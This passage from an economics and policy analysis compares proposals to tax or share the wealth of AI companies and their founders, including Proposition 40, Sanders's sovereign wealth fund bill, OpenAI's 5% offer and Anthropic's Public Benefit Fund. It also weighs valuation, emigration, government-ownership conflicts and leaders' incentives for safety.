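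An executive who tells the public that a product might be catastrophic, and keeps building it, gives plaintiffs their best evidence. Using such warnings in court is a clever tactic, but if it wins cases, lawyers will advise executives to stop giving them, and the public will know less about what the people closest to the technology fear.

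## Proposals to tax or share AI fortunes

The nonprofits that sued in November want a court to stop AI companies from building more powerful models. Other critics would let the companies continue but require them or their owners to share the proceeds. The table lists the main proposals as of early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who pays | How much | Who controls the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
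| Windfall clause (2020) | Companies with enormous profits | A rising share of profit | Set by agreement in advance | Never became industry practice |
| California's Proposition 40 | Californians worth over $1 billion | 5% of their wealth, once | The state, mostly for health care | Rejected in November 2026 |
| OpenAI's suggestion | Leading AI companies | 5% of their shares | A US public fund | In early talks in July 2026 |
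| Sanders's bill | AI businesses with sales over $200 million | 50% of their shares | A federal commission and Congress | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's shareholders | 5% of its shares, perhaps more later | Anthropic's board, for now | Shares contributed in October 2026 |
| Amodei's taxes | AI companies or people with capital gains | Not specified | Congress | Suggested in June 2026 |

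### What critics and the public say

Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, argued in *The System* (2020) that a small group of very rich Americans uses its money to bend the economy's rules in its favour. Critics now say the same of technology leaders. Dash (2026), in *The new robber barons aren’t ready for the fight*, compares them to the oil and steel barons of the past. He calls the largest technology companies and their founders "completely unregulated and unaccountable", and says that nearly a million technology workers have lost their jobs while executives survive scandals.

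Dash's phrase "completely unregulated" goes too far, given how many courts and attorneys general pursued these companies in 2026. He also doesn't show how many of the lost jobs were due to AI. His point about accountability is stronger, since public shareholders can't outvote the founders of SpaceX or Anthropic.

Polls also find distrust, though the most detailed one predates the fortunes of 2026. In August 2024, 59% of the 5,410 American adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. When asked whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm them personally, 24% expected a benefit and 43% expected harm, compared with 76% and 15% of AI experts. In another Pew survey in early 2025, 67% had an unfavourable opinion of Zuckerberg and 54% of Musk, who was then cutting federal jobs for President Trump. None of these questions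 was about the leaders' wealth.

The Common Dreams opinion piece *Why US Voters of All Political Stripes Loath the Big Tech Billionaires* (October 2026) presents dislike of these billionaires as common to both parties. The vote in California two weeks later suggests that many people who dislike billionaires are still unwilling to tax their wealth.

### California's billionaire tax

Proposition 40 would have charged Californians worth more than $1 billion a one-time tax of 5% on most of their wealth, including stakes in companies (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). A health workers' union, SEIU-UHW, proposed it to make up for federal cuts to health care and expected it to raise $100 billion.

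Voters rejected California's billionaire tax by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). They also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Only another public vote can undo the ban (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*). The union behind the tax had said it would try again in 2028, but it would now have to overturn the ban as well.

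The campaign is evidence for the critics' charge about money and politics. Opponents outspent supporters by about ten to one, with large donations from Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The opponents' $378 million was under 0.4% of what the union expected the tax to raise, so it was a very good investment if it changed the result, which would have taken a shift of under three percentage points. But Governor Gavin Newsom, the California Teachers Association and Planned Parenthood's California branch also opposed the tax, arguing that one-time money would not fix the state's finances, and they may have persuaded many Democrats.

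The same voters extended a tax on incomes above $371,000. Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted higher rates for high earners. Such taxes are easier to pass but raise little from a fortune held in shares. Altman's $66,000 salary from OpenAI, for example, is far below these thresholds.

### The windfall clause

Proposals for AI companies to share their gains predate those gains. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to be a noticeable share of the world economy. Under their illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

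World output is now about $120 trillion a year, so payments would start at a yearly profit of $120 billion. A company with a profit of $1.2 trillion would owe about $11 billion, and one with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe about $251 billion. Anthropic's adjusted profit of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026 was far below the threshold.

The clause was designed for a time when nobody knew which company would win. Signing it would have cost each company little, because it would probably never have to pay. That is much less true now that a few companies are clearly ahead. The clause is also based on profits, while the fortunes of 2026 come from share prices, so a founder can become a billionaire long before the company owes anything.

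### OpenAI's 5% and Sanders's 50%

Newer proposals would give the public shares in AI companies, which gain value as soon as investors expect profits. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI suggested a "public wealth fund" in an April 2026 policy paper that also raised the possibility of higher taxes on top earners' capital gains and on returns from AI. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was proposing that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to such a fund (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put OpenAI's own offer at 1% to 5% and said the company had been discussing the idea with the White House for over a year.

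The proposal is modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, according to *OpenAI's Bizarre Master Plan* by exploringchatgpt. The talks were still conceptual, and a deal might need an act of Congress. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would be worth $42.6 billion.

Altman has argued that a financial stake for the public is the best way to share AI's benefits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Giving up a stake would cost him little personally, since he owns almost none of OpenAI. If the company issued new shares for a public fund, the OpenAI Foundation, itself a charity, would lose roughly $11 billion.

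Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill covers businesses that run AI data centres, make AI chips, develop large models or build advanced robots, if their yearly sales from this work exceed $200 million. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of the total, with voting rights. A company with 18 billion shares would issue another 18 billion, and each old share would lose half its value if the company's total value stayed the same.

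The new shares would have to match the existing ones class by class, so a founder's share of the votes would fall from 80% to about 40%. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI businesses from the rest, and only those businesses would owe shares.

A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and appoint directors to company boards. The president would choose the commissioners from lists by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, with no more than four from one party. The directors it appoints could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of the company's finances, even where corporate law would normally forbid it.

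Sanders justifies the 50% stake by arguing that AI models are built on humanity's collective writing, art and code. This is a decent argument that the companies owe the public something, since they used this material mostly without paying for it. It does little to explain why the public should get half of each company instead of 5% or 80%. It is also an odd basis for taking shares in a chipmaker, which didn't train models on this material.

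Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) noted that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it. Trump has said that "pieces could be given to the American public", so some form of public stake has supporters in both parties.

### What a stake is worth to each person

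A 5% stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's value at its IPO, is worth $75 billion. The United States has about 343 million residents, so a single payout would come to:

$75 billion ÷ 343 million ≈ $219 each

The government could make this payment only once, because it would have to sell the shares to fund it. If it instead kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value every year, the rate in Sanders's bill, each resident would get about $11 a year.

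| Public stake | Value | Per resident, once | Per resident, each year at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $124 | $6 |
| 5% of a $1.5 trillion company | $75 billion | $219 | $11 |
| 50% of a $1.5 trillion company | $750 billion | $2,187 | $109 |
| Sanders's whole fund, by his estimate | $7 trillion | $20,408 | $1,020 |

The last row uses the estimate in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a statement from Sanders's office. A 5% stake in one company is therefore mostly symbolic at today's prices, but it would matter if AI companies grew tenfold while wages fell.

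The $1,020 may also be hard to pay. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, because the fund could not sell its shares. He acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable. Paying out 5% of $7 trillion would take $350 billion a year, and the companies would have to distribute $700 billion a year in dividends to supply it, because private shareholders would get the other half.

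The fund's half of Anthropic would have to yield $37.5 billion a year, while the company's entire adjusted profit was running at about $3.2 billion. Chipmakers earn far more and could pay part of the difference. But in its early years the fund would have to pay out less than Sanders suggests or find some way to sell shares.

### Anthropic's own fund

On 18 October 2026, eight days before filing for its IPO, Anthropic announced a fund that would hold 5% of the company's shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund could make large donations to charities and direct payments to particular groups of people, such as workers disrupted by AI. The company says none of the fund's equity will go to lobbying or political giving.

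The S-1 puts the contribution at 846,840,960 shares, according to *Five Percent, If* (2026), an analysis by Token Runner, a site built with Anthropic's model. The shares were worth $70 billion at the IPO price. The announcement had made the contribution subject to stockholder approval, but the S-1 reported it as done and did not mention a vote.

The fund is a subsidiary that Anthropic wholly owns, so for now the company holds these shares in itself. Until the fund gives away or sells shares, nobody outside gains anything and other shareholders' economic stakes don't shrink. Anthropic's board decides on payouts until it approves a separate governance structure for the fund. The fund is therefore best understood as permission to spend up to 5% of the company on good causes. It could become a firmer commitment if Anthropic set a minimum yearly payout and handed the decisions to independent trustees.

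Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. That figure combines the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares, the fund's giving, and employees' donations. The fund's giving would come mostly from shareholders other than the seven founders, because they own only about 9% of Anthropic.

### Amodei's and Musk's proposals

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, the government would probably need to support many people's incomes for the long term. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) says a basic income could be financed by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. The title slightly overstates the proposal, which is conditional. Anthropic described three levels of disruption, in which unemployment, then 4.3%, reaches 5%, 10% or an "unprecedented" level. It listed basic income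 and public ownership funds as responses to the third.

Sanders's bill cites Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk as industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund. Anthropic had suggested the idea for an extreme scenario, and Musk had instead proposed a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal cheque. Musk has also promised SpaceX shares for children, which would be a gift on terms he chooses.

A higher capital gains tax would fit easily into the existing tax system, but Americans owe it only when they sell. A founder who borrows against shares and keeps them until death may never pay it, and heirs generally owe nothing on gains made before they inherited. Donors usually owe nothing on shares they give to charity either. The tax would therefore raise little from the Anthropic founders if they kept their pledge, unless Congress also changed these rules.

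### Valuing shares, selling them and moving away

A wealth tax requires valuing a person's shares. That is hard for private companies, as the conflicting estimates of Altman's stake in Helion show, and even the price of listed shares can change a lot between the valuation and the tax bill. The owner must then find the cash. A founder with $20 billion of Anthropic shares would have owed California about $1 billion when the founders could not sell most of their shares. Proposition 40 would have let people spread the payment over five years, and banks lend readily to people with such fortunes, so most billionaires could have managed to raise the cash. It would have been harder for the owner of a startup whose value collapsed after the valuation date.

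Paying in shares avoids much of this, because nobody has to value a company or sell anything before it hands over 5% or 50% of its equity. Sanders's fund would need valuations only to work out its yearly payout. For unlisted companies, it would use recent transactions or appraisals.

Opponents of Proposition 40 also warned that billionaires would leave California and stop paying state income tax. The measure applied to billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, so moving after the vote would not have exempted them from it. Some billionaires, including Google co-founder Larry Page, reportedly cut ties with the state before that date. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was "perfectly fine" with the tax.

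California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office expected the tax on billionaires to raise tens of billions of dollars once, but to cost the state hundreds of millions or more a year in lost income tax. If the tax had raised $50 billion, losses of $1 billion a year would have taken 50 years to cancel out that revenue, and losses of $5 billion a year would have taken ten. The size of the losses would have depended largely on whether billionaires believed the tax would happen only once, and the union's plan to return in 2028 gave them reason to doubt it.

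Leaving the United States to avoid a tax is harder than leaving California, because the federal government taxes citizens wherever they live. Sanders's bill would also cover a company that moved abroad if its managers stayed in America or most of its shareholders remained the same. The bigger risk is probably that investors would fund new AI companies elsewhere if they expected to lose half of any American one that succeeded.

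### A government that owns what it regulates

In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that a government with a large stake would control AI companies and have a reason to keep them from ever failing. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from bailing them out, but a later Congress could use other money, and would be strongly tempted to if a crash threatened everyone's yearly payment.

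The same conflict could weaken safety rules. A regulator who delays a dangerous model may lower the value of the public's shares, much as a founder who delays one may lower the value of their own. Hardly any voter would notice a cut to a payment of $11 a year per person, but if the payment were $1,000, a politician who wanted to slow AI down would be asking every family of four to risk part of a $4,000 annual income.

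Even a small stake can cause problems if a company offers it to win favour. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's proposal was meant to "secure good relations with the administration and address political blowback", as quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. An administration that had accepted $42.6 billion from OpenAI might be reluctant to sue the company later. If every leading developer gave the same percentage, at least none would gain favour over its rivals.

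A government could reduce these conflicts by putting the shares in an independent fund that would collect money from them but have no voting rights. Sanders would reject this because he wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no" to harmful uses of AI. The government can also block such uses through ordinary regulation, without owning shares, but only if Congress passes the laws.

### Effects on what leaders are rewarded for

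Most of these proposals change who gets the money after an AI company succeeds. They affect leaders' incentives mainly by shrinking the leaders' stakes. The economists' model of measured and unmeasured tasks gives a rough idea of how much this might matter. The table uses the same starting values as before (k = 0.5 and a reward for safety of 0.6) and assumes the reward for safety stays the same.

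| Leader's stake | Reward for growth | Growth effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 5% smaller | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| 50% smaller | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

In the model, diluting a founder's stake by 5% makes little difference, while diluting it by 50% more than triples safety effort. The 50% dilution also cuts total effort by about a third, which is what opponents of such taxes fear. Real founders would probably change both their safety effort and their total effort by less than this, because even half of a $20 billion stake is a strong incentive, and leaders who mainly want influence would want it just as much after dilution.

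Anthropic's fund also rewards growth. The board may add up to 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the IPO price. The first milestone is $124.50 a share, which would value the company at about $2.25 trillion, and the price must stay above it on at least 90 of 120 trading days. Anthropic contrasts this with the escalating awards that technology companies give their executives. The recipients do differ, but the trigger is much like the one in Musk's Tesla award. Like the founders' pledge, the fund gives people who care about its good works another reason to want a higher share price. Anthropic could instead have tied the extra shares to outside evaluators' findings on safety.

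Sanders's commission could directly change how executives are rewarded, since its directors would vote on executives' pay and could insist that bonuses depend on safety. They could also press a company to delay a model. But the bill would bar the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies. This clause is meant to protect competition, but it might well prevent the government from using its shares to make OpenAI, Anthropic and Google slow down together.
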